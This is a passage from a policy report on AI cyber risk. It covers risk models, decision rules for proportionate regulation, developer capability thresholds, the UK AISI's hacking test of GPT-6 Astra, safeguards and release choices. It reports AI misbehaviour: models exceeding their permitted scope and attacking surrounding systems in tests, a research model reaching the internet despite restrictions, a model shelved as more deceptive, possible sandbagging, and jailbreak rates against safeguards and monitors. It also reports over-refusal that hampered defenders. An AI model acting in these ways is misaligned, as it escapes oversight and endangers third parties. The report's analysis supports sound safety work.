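The nine risk models also assume that attackers can use everything an AI model is capable of. Murray and colleagues could have multiplied the results by the chance that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards, but they left this out because determined attackers can currently get most of what they want despite those safeguards. The results are therefore closer to the risk from an unrestricted model than to the risk from one with working safeguards.

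Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Once an AI model solves every task, the risk model gives it the same expected loss as any later, more capable model. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that the AI of 2025 was far from completing, but these may also be outdated soon. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and then found that new models exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

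A low score can also mislead. If testers don't bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that relies on the benchmark will be too low. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted tests designed for particular attack scenarios. They treated existing benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or damaging its use would be.

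### Factors that move together

The nine losses in the table are equally likely only if the number of groups is unrelated to the damage per success. But more criminals will probably take up ransomware if it pays better. If the two quantities were always both low, both middle or both high, the only possible losses would be $10 million, $50 million and $600 million, and the expected loss would rise from $135 million to $220 million.

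Murray and colleagues account for some of these links. They ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, and they tie the factors to the same measures of AI ability. They leave out other links to keep the model simple, including the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they say that a higher chance should attract more attackers. Adding every link would take much more guesswork, since five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra estimates could defeat the purpose of adding them.

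### Would it be better to ask directly?

Some critics would describe an AI model to experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could then allow for effects that the nine risk models leave out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack or companies spending more on security after heavy losses.

The SaferAI team replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a single total can't. But Murray and colleagues accept that splitting an attack too finely leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgment. The experts may also imagine different methods at each step, in which case the combined result doesn't describe an attack that could really happen.

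Neither approach is clearly better. In Halstead and Righetti's worm survey, asking directly about total annual damage produced expected losses several times higher than calculating them from a narrower question, which is some reason to distrust direct answers. The sensible course is to ask both ways and investigate any large gap. Jackson, Murray and colleagues favor using several models with different assumptions. Even if two models give different annual losses, the same defense may reduce the loss most in both, which is enough information for many decisions.

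No one has yet checked the nine models against real losses. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without AI help. They also predict that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. Security companies could check for this increase, but it will be hard to show that AI caused it, because AI models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time.

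## Which responses are proportionate when the odds are so uncertain?

A response is proportionate when its cost and any harm it does are reasonable for the risk it removes. People can judge this fairly easily when they know the size of the risk. They don't know it for severe incidents caused by AI agents, and the main rules for deciding under uncertainty can lead to different choices.

The rules give different answers in the following invented example. Suppose a government is considering whether to require a person to approve every change that an AI agent makes to software on which thousands of organizations depend. The requirement would cost $200 million a year in reviewers' wages and slower releases, and would cut the annual chance of a severe incident by a third. Nobody knows what that chance is or how much the incident would cost.

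### Comparing the cost with the expected loss

The expected-value rule is to adopt a measure if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. If *p* is the annual chance of an incident and *L* is the loss, the approval requirement prevents an average loss of *pL*/3 a year. That exceeds its annual cost of $200 million if *pL* is more than $600 million. The annual chance therefore has to be above 6% for a $10 billion incident, but only above 1.2% for a $50 billion incident.

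The government only needs to judge whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. Two experts who put the chance of a $50 billion incident at 2% and 10% should both support the requirement. The decision is harder when the estimate is close to the threshold. The historical rate of $10 billion worms, about 6% a year, is almost exactly the break-even figure, but it is based on NotPetya alone. One more such worm, or one fewer, would have put the rate clearly above or below break-even. NotPetya also didn't involve an AI agent.

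Most people would also pay something extra to avoid a very large loss. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, compares losing $20 for certain with a 1% chance of losing $1,980. Most people would rather lose the $20, even though the gamble has a smaller expected loss of $19.80. A government with the same attitude, facing a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, might adopt the approval requirement even though it would prevent only $167 million in losses a year on average. How much extra to pay depends on how badly the loss would hurt, which expected value doesn't measure.

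### Can the largest losses decide everything?

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that expected value could fail altogether when losses have a heavy tail. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from the fact that people have only a limited number of observations for estimating how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for errors in that estimate raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. For example, a bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has much heavier tails.

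Weitzman then considers how much the extreme outcomes would hurt. An extra dollar is worth far more to people who have lost nearly everything, and in his model its value grows exponentially with the scale of the disaster. Larger disasters are less likely, but their probability falls much more slowly than the value of a dollar rises. Their product therefore grows without limit, and so does the amount people should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because any finite amount leaves some doubt about how likely the extreme outcomes are. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

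Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he ties to how highly a society values its own survival. The answer then depends on that value, which nobody knows. If a society values survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption, Weitzman calculates that it should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. At 100 times, roughly his figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

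William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy or aversion to risk is very high. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simplified version in which the probability of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and α measures aversion to risk. The expected harm is finite if *k* + 2 − α is above zero. It is therefore finite when *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite when *k* = 1 and α = 3.5.

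Nordhaus also finds some of the implications absurd. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. The theorem also covers only how bad the future might be and doesn't show what any policy would change. If no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, the risk they pose is no reason to choose one policy over another.

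Later evidence from climate economics is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021) found no support for the theorem in two of three models, and support in the third only at low discount rates, which give future losses nearly as much weight as present ones. When they analyzed many published estimates, they could not reject the theorem.

The infinite version of Weitzman's argument doesn't fit most cyber incidents. He makes an exception where prior knowledge limits the total damage, and even a $100 billion attack would cost less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Someone who thinks an attack could end with people permanently losing control of AI would deny that there is such a limit. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among possible nightmares, though he thought climate change was more serious.

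Even so, whether a measure is worth its cost can depend on the tail. Nordhaus suggests a test, using the example of how far from a fault people should be allowed to build. An analyst first works out the distance using only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance, then adds those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, rarer earthquakes don't matter much.

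The same test works for the approval requirement. Suppose there is a 2% annual chance of losing at least $10 billion. The table shows how the expected annual loss changes as the government includes larger incidents in the calculation, under two assumptions about how quickly the chance falls as losses grow.

| Largest loss included | Chance falls tenfold when the loss is ten times larger | Chance falls a hundredfold when the loss is ten times larger |
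|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $460 million | $360 million |
| $1 trillion | $920 million | $396 million |
| $10 trillion | $1.4 billion | $400 million |

In the right-hand column, the total levels off at $400 million, short of the $600 million needed for the requirement to pay for itself. In the middle column, the total keeps growing, but the requirement pays for itself only if losses above about $200 billion are possible. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit for a worm today is about $150 billion. Whether the requirement is worthwhile therefore depends on a dispute about losses that have never occurred. Nordhaus's point about asteroids applies here too, since the largest losses count in favor of the requirement only if human reviewers would catch the attacks that cause them.

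Weitzman didn't want governments to apply the theorem mechanically. He asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and recommended judging each case separately. But he objected to treating a small, uncertain probability as if it were zero. His objection still seems right for cyber incidents, where an analyst who leaves out losses above $100 billion needs to justify that cutoff.

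### Better safe than sorry?

Sunstein's argument depends on the difference between weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this version, a government could adopt the approval requirement before anyone had proved that agents will cause a severe incident, but it would still have to ask whether the requirement was worth $200 million a year.

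Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, regulation is required whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost of regulating is high. Many versions also place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. No software company could prove that its agents will never cause a severe incident, so this requirement would probably amount to a ban on agents.

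Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but denies other patients drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power can lead a country to burn more coal. In the invented example, agents also write security patches, and waiting for approval leaves customers exposed for longer. The approval requirement therefore creates a possible risk of its own, so the strong version forbids it too.

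Sunstein thinks the strong version seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, and they worry most about events that come easily to mind. After the break-ins of 2026, an attack by a swarm of agents is easier to picture than an attack that an agent prevented by finding the flaw first.

A defender of the principle could limit it to catastrophes, so that a government would avoid whichever option risked one. That rule would be useful when only one option carried that risk. In software maintenance, both options might, since slow patching helped WannaCry spread.

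Sunstein prefers to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls. He also largely approves of the European Commission's guidance from 2000, which calls for proportionate measures based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. For AI agents, a government might first require companies to report near misses, then require approvals if the reports showed that agents often made dangerous changes.

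### What overreaction costs

Overreaction is a particular problem in cybersecurity because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A model can't help a software maker fix flaws if it can't look for them, or help a victim investigate an attack if it refuses to read malicious code. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the intrusion, and its staff might have lost days if they hadn't had an openly downloadable model to fall back on.

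This is only one case, and nobody has estimated it in dollars. But restrictions that legitimate companies obey but criminals can evade are likely to hurt defenders more than attackers.

Side effects like these can change the answer in the invented example. Suppose slower patches raise the chance of a severe incident by a tenth of its original level. The approval requirement then cuts that chance by 23% instead of 33%, and the break-even chance for a $10 billion incident rises from 6% to 8.6%. If slower patches also add $100 million a year to losses from ordinary attacks, the break-even chance rises to about 13%. Exempting urgent patches from approval might remove most of this harm, but an attacker who had hijacked an agent could then label a malicious change as urgent.

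Governments can also respond too slowly to real dangers. Sunstein mentions a collection of case studies in which they did, including asbestos and sulfur dioxide. The argument against overreaction is a reason to count a measure's side effects, but not to assume that they always outweigh its benefits.

### Minimizing regret

Some rules try to do without probabilities. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available, judged in hindsight. For a strategy *j* in a future *f*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as

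Regret(*j*, *f*) = max over *j*′ of Performance(*j*′, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*)

where *j*′ runs through all the available strategies. The minimax regret rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician L. J. Savage offered it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities, provided that they can find a strategy whose largest possible loss everyone would still regard as acceptable.

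Suppose the government considers two descriptions of the risk. In the low case, there is a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss, and in the high case, a 15% chance of a $100 billion loss. Hindsight here means learning which description was true, not whether an incident occurred.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss without the requirement | $100 million | $15 billion |
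| Loss that the requirement prevents | $33 million | $5 billion |
| Regret if the government acts | $167 million | None |
| Regret if it does nothing | None | $4.8 billion |

Acting costs at most $167 million in hindsight, while doing nothing can cost $4.8 billion, so a government that follows the rule acts.

The weakness of minimizing the largest regret is that it can justify spending far more than the requirement saves. If the requirement cost an amount *C*, the largest regret would be *C* − $33 million from acting and $5 billion − *C* from doing nothing. These are equal when *C* is about $2.5 billion, so a government following this rule would pay anything up to that amount. At that price, it would spend about 75 times as much as it saved in the low case.

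That limit is the average of what the requirement prevents in the two cases, so the rule gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation that assigns each case a 50% chance. Adding a dozen cases between these two would not change the limit, even if every expert thought one of them was right.

Whoever sets the worst case therefore controls the result. If the worst case the government considers is a 5% chance of a $50 billion loss, the most it would pay falls to about $430 million. If someone persuades it to include a 15% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the figure rises to about $25 billion. According to Lempert and colleagues, Savage noted that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, that participants can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs, and that it gives a view held by one person as much weight as a view held by many.

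The government can still use the regrets to work out how likely the high case would have to be for acting to make sense. If acting costs $200 million, the threshold is about 3.4%, since a 3.4% chance of gaining $4.8 billion balances a 96.6% chance of losing $167 million. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is higher than 3.4%. If acting costs $2.5 billion, they would have to think the high case was about as likely as the low one.

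### Testing a measure against many futures

Lempert, Popper and Bankes, at the research organization RAND, developed robust decision making for problems with such uncertain odds. An analyst looks for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best strategy for one forecast. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a promising strategy does badly. People then revise the strategy and test it again. They also repeat the comparison using different measures of success, because the people involved in a decision may disagree about values as well as facts.

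The table uses nine possible futures to illustrate the idea. It lists the annual gain or loss from the approval requirement in each, after subtracting the requirement's $200 million cost.

| Annual chance of an incident | $10 billion incident | $50 billion incident | $100 billion incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$167 million | −$33 million | +$133 million |
| 5% | −$33 million | +$633 million | +$1.5 billion |
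| 15% | +$300 million | +$2.3 billion | +$4.8 billion |

The requirement produces a net benefit in six of the nine futures, and in the other three it loses no more than its cost. Nobody has shown that the nine futures are equally likely, so the chance of a net benefit may not be six in nine.

Looking for ways the review requirement could fail is more useful than counting the futures in which it comes out ahead. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers do their job well. If they approve nearly everything without reading it, the requirement might cut the chance of an incident by only a tenth, and would then come out ahead in four of the nine futures. The quality of the reviews therefore matters about as much as the odds of an attack, and is much easier to measure. The government could test it by slipping harmless changes that look dangerous into the queue and counting how many the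 reviewers stop.

A strategy can also do well in more futures if it changes as people learn. When Lempert and colleagues tried their method on global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust and then tested strategies that responded to new information. The government in the example could begin by applying the requirement to only the most widely used software, which would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance of an incident by a tenth. It would lose at most $30 million a year in the low case, but in the high case it would give up about $3.3 billion for each year it delayed the full requirement.

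Starting small therefore makes sense only if warning signs are likely to arrive soon. Severe incidents are too rare to serve as warnings, but near misses and dangerous changes that reviewers stop should be more frequent. The government should also decide in advance how many of these would trigger the full requirement, because decision-makers sometimes put off hard choices by pretending to be adaptive, as Lempert and colleagues warn.

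Robust decision making still requires judgment about which futures to include. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, but the impossible ones could bring back the problem of an exaggerated worst case. They recommend re-examining any future that proves decisive and removing it if it isn't plausible. They also accept that few strategies do well in every future, so decision makers must know which futures they are choosing to neglect.

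### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this standard in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and could leave the work undone only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats this test as a deliberate bias toward safety.

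No fixed formula defines gross disproportion. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes dividing the cost by the benefit and comparing the result with a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start with factors from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

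With a factor of 3, the government would adopt the approval requirement unless it cost more than three times the loss it prevented. The break-even chance falls accordingly:

| Most the government will pay for each dollar of loss prevented | $10 billion incident | $50 billion incident |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (expected value) | 6% | 1.2% |
| $2 | 3% | 0.6% |
| $3 | 2% | 0.4% |
| $10 | 0.6% | 0.12% |

This is only an analogy, because the factors were meant for deaths and injuries at work, not for lost revenue. It is also hard to apply to rare cyber incidents. The factor is supposed to increase with the risk, so people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about the factor.

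Some of HSE's other guidance carries over more easily. An employer has to count lost productivity as a cost, but it can't skip a measure because it is short of money. If several measures pass the test, it should choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. It shouldn't introduce a measure that creates more risk than it removes. It also can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice, which in cybersecurity presumably includes keeping backups and limiting access.

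Critics say the rule is too cautious. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a court's view that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the government commissioned, proposes replacing it with a test of what is proportionate. It also recommends that the government, not each regulator, decide how much risk is tolerable. Feedback from the nuclear industry in *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* includes cases in which excessive caution increased some other risk or reduced a project's benefits.

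In March 2026 the government said it was carrying out the review's recommendations and expected to finish by the end of 2027, according to *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. The industry has an interest in cheaper regulation, but its complaint is much the same as Sunstein's. A bias toward safety works only if the people applying it consider the dangers their precautions create as well as the ones they are meant to prevent.

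### What makes a measure easier to justify

A low cost makes a measure easier to justify under every rule except the strongest forms of precaution, under which cost is irrelevant. If the approval requirement cost $20 million a year instead of $200 million, the break-even chance for a $10 billion incident would fall from 6% to 0.6%, and the largest possible regret from adopting the requirement would be less than $20 million.

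Preventing ordinary losses strengthens the case for a requirement almost as much. If the reviewers also caught common mistakes and minor intrusions that would have cost $150 million a year, the effect on severe incidents would have to justify only the remaining $50 million, and the break-even chance for a $10 billion incident would be 1.5%. Ordinary losses are also frequent enough for the government to check within a year or two whether the reviewers are reducing them. Tested backups and faster patching have the same advantage, since companies need them whether or not an agent ever causes a severe incident.

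The government loses less from a mistaken measure if it can reverse it. If it can end the requirement after a year, it risks $200 million. If it has to spend $1 billion at the start on a review system with no other use, it can't recover that money if the risk turns out to be low. However, a temporary measure may have permanent effects, for example if specialists leave the field while it is in force.

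Information can be worth paying for even if it prevents nothing directly. Suppose the government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces the low case and a 20% chance of a case with a 5% annual risk of a $50 billion incident. The approval requirement would lose about $7 million a year on average, so the government wouldn't adopt it. If an incident-reporting system could reveal the true case, the government would adopt the requirement only when it was worthwhile, and would gain $127 million a year on average. It could pay up to that much each year for the reports. Real reports would be less conclusive and so worth less, and they would be worth nothing if no plausible finding could change the decision.

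Expensive measures that work only against severe incidents need much better evidence. Suppose that banning agents from software maintenance would cost $20 billion a year and halve the chance of a severe incident. The ban would pay for itself only if expected losses without it exceeded $40 billion a year, equivalent to more than a 40% annual chance of a $100 billion incident. The typical Sentinel forecaster put the chance of a cyberattack that large at about 5%. But a government using minimax regret would still adopt the ban if a single participant persuaded it to consider a 15% chance of a $1 trillion loss.

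## When should a developer restrict, delay or withhold a model?

The largest AI developers base this decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its policy, and still released it in September 2026 because it judged the new safeguards good enough.

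### From an attack scenario to a threshold

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes how the Forum's members set these thresholds. They start with a severe outcome, such as another attack like NotPetya, and list the steps an attacker would have to complete. They then identify the steps that stop most attackers today and assess whether AI could help attackers complete them.

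Suppose a developer is worried about a gang that wants to shut down a chain of hospitals. The gang can already rent servers and negotiate ransoms, but it can't find unknown flaws in the hospitals' software, so the developer would test whether its model can find and exploit such flaws. If it can, the developer might train the model to refuse requests for this kind of help, watch for customers who keep making them, or offer the full model only to people it has vetted.

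A developer could tie its safeguards to the estimated risk instead, but the estimates are too unreliable. It could also use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise. These are some of their cyber thresholds as of January 2026:

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
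|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
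| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automate a complete break-in to a well-protected corporate network |

These definitions leave a lot to judgment. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, so someone still has to estimate the risk. The Forum acknowledges that developers haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as state-of-the-art security. Most frameworks also focus on help for unskilled attackers, although states were behind both big worms of 2017.

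The tests have limits too. When a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score doesn't show how much more it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but says it isn't yet clear which combination is enough.

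OpenAI acted before its evidence was complete. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on September 1. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous result, because waiting mainly hurts the developer, while a wrong guess could harm everyone else.

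### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

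The models had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. AISI told them only this goal and had not planted a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, an attacker with unrestricted access to the newer model could try 1,000 companies for $168,000. Even if only 1% of the attempts worked, each break-in would cost less than $17,000.

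Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one of Windows' defenses was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI calls this starting point "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the models could break into a network from outside.

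Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least 78% against this network under these conditions, at the 95% confidence level. They are much weaker evidence about other networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real corporate networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed.

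Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said the findings supported the "Critical" rating for both models. A model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating, and the test is relevant to the second, which concerns carrying out new kinds of attack when given a high-level goal. The test is strong evidence that the models can work alone and invent methods, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack "end-to-end", as the definition requires, because they began partway through.

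OpenAI's own experts assessed the first condition. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both, though two products are arguably not "many". Irregular, the testing firm involved in most of the 2026 break-ins, also evaluated the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Both accounts can be right because developers and testers have no shared definition of "hardened".

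### Safeguards on a hosted model

The least restrictive response is to release the model but keep it on the developer's own servers, where the developer can filter requests and cut off customers. OpenAI did this with Astra. In the company's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful cyber requests that testers had written to get around its safeguards, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, a person who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success if nothing else stopped them.

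OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs, stricter refusals for customers it considers risky, and monitors that can stop an agent from taking unauthorized actions. It is hard to predict how well such safeguards will hold up. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time it took to find a general method had increased from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

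These measures also cost money and get in the way of legitimate work. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI warned customers that the system would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks, including defensive security work and tasks unrelated to security.

Filtering requests doesn't address overreach, where the agent does something nobody asked for. OpenAI tested for this by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. However, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers saw Astra go beyond its permitted scope and found gaps in the monitoring. A model that passes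 its developer's tests can still misbehave in situations the developer didn't anticipate.

### Vetted access

Developers can give trusted security specialists a less restricted model than everyone else gets. OpenAI's program for this, Daybreak, has two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue got GPT-5.6 Sol without its external cyber filters, and members of Daybreak Red got GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for advanced security research.

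The two tiers differed greatly in which requests they would answer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 2% for the Daybreak Blue version and 1.5% for the ordinary version. Removing the external filters made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because the model's training still led it to refuse. The lower tier would have been of very little use to a defender who needed to check whether a flaw was exploitable.

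The Frontier Model Forum points out that applicants for vetted access can forge credentials, employees can misuse legitimate access, and small organizations may lack the staff to complete a demanding application. A strict process could therefore exclude a small hospital while admitting a large security company with a dishonest employee. Vetting still greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse the full model and gives the developer someone to contact when a customer does something suspicious.

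### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give defenders access first and release the model more widely later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, initially limiting it to vetted organizations. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

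OpenAI's staged release of Astra was much shorter. It first gave the model to a limited group of organizations and planned to offer it to paying users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days are enough to notice an obvious fault in the product, but not to find and repair flaws in widely used software. OpenAI held back Astra's advanced cyber abilities for longer, so the short wait applied to a restricted version.

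OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders now have a temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window". OpenAI wants governments to require developers, users and the companies that run AI models to secure the systems they control during this period. But attackers can still exploit a flaw months after a vetted researcher reports it if nobody has installed the patch.

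### Delaying development

Restricting a release does little to reduce the risks of training, testing or storing a model. A developer that wants more time to address them has to delay the work itself. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company said it wanted to improve security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and related work.

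Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, which offsets part of the delay, and other developers haven't stopped.

A three-day delay prevents little damage by itself unless the risk is very high. If AI agents would otherwise cause an average loss of $100 million a year, it would prevent less than $1 million of damage. At $15 billion a year, it would prevent about $123 million. The stronger argument for Anthropic's delay is that it gives the company time to make its systems harder to break into. A thief who copied a model could run it without safeguards, so preventing one theft might avert far more damage than the three-day delay itself.

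OpenAI has also interrupted its work, but in response to incidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused some training for two weeks and its largest reinforcement learning run until August 28. On September 20, a research model in training got limited internet access despite the company's network restrictions. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The system still depends on someone giving that order, and in June OpenAI's staff saw an alert but let the test continue.

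### Not releasing a model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI therefore shelved it because of its behavior, not a new level of cyber ability, so a developer that looked only at capability thresholds could have missed the problem.

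Withholding GPT-6.1 kept its abilities off the market only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and in AISI's test it was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. That is reasonable if the later model behaves better. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI expects the extra evidence it now requires to slow its releases.

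A model can also cause harm without being released, as OpenAI's research model did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer still has to contain it and keep it from being stolen.

### Models that nobody can recall

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Those developers can't withdraw the copies afterward or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further on harmful examples.

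AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If AISI's gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in ability. It thinks they may reach comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

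The gap limits how long a restriction on a closed model can help. A gap of four to seven months covers the two weeks to three months that Halstead and Righetti allow for patching, but it may not cover the six to twelve months before rewritten software starts to help defenders. Organizations that can't patch quickly, such as those with old industrial equipment, may benefit little from the restriction.

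Restricting closed models can still help. An attacker in December 2026 can't use a model that will come out in April 2027, and several months of patching could prevent a major attack. But a developer that publishes weights has to decide before release, for every future user, because it can't reverse the decision later.

### What the law requires

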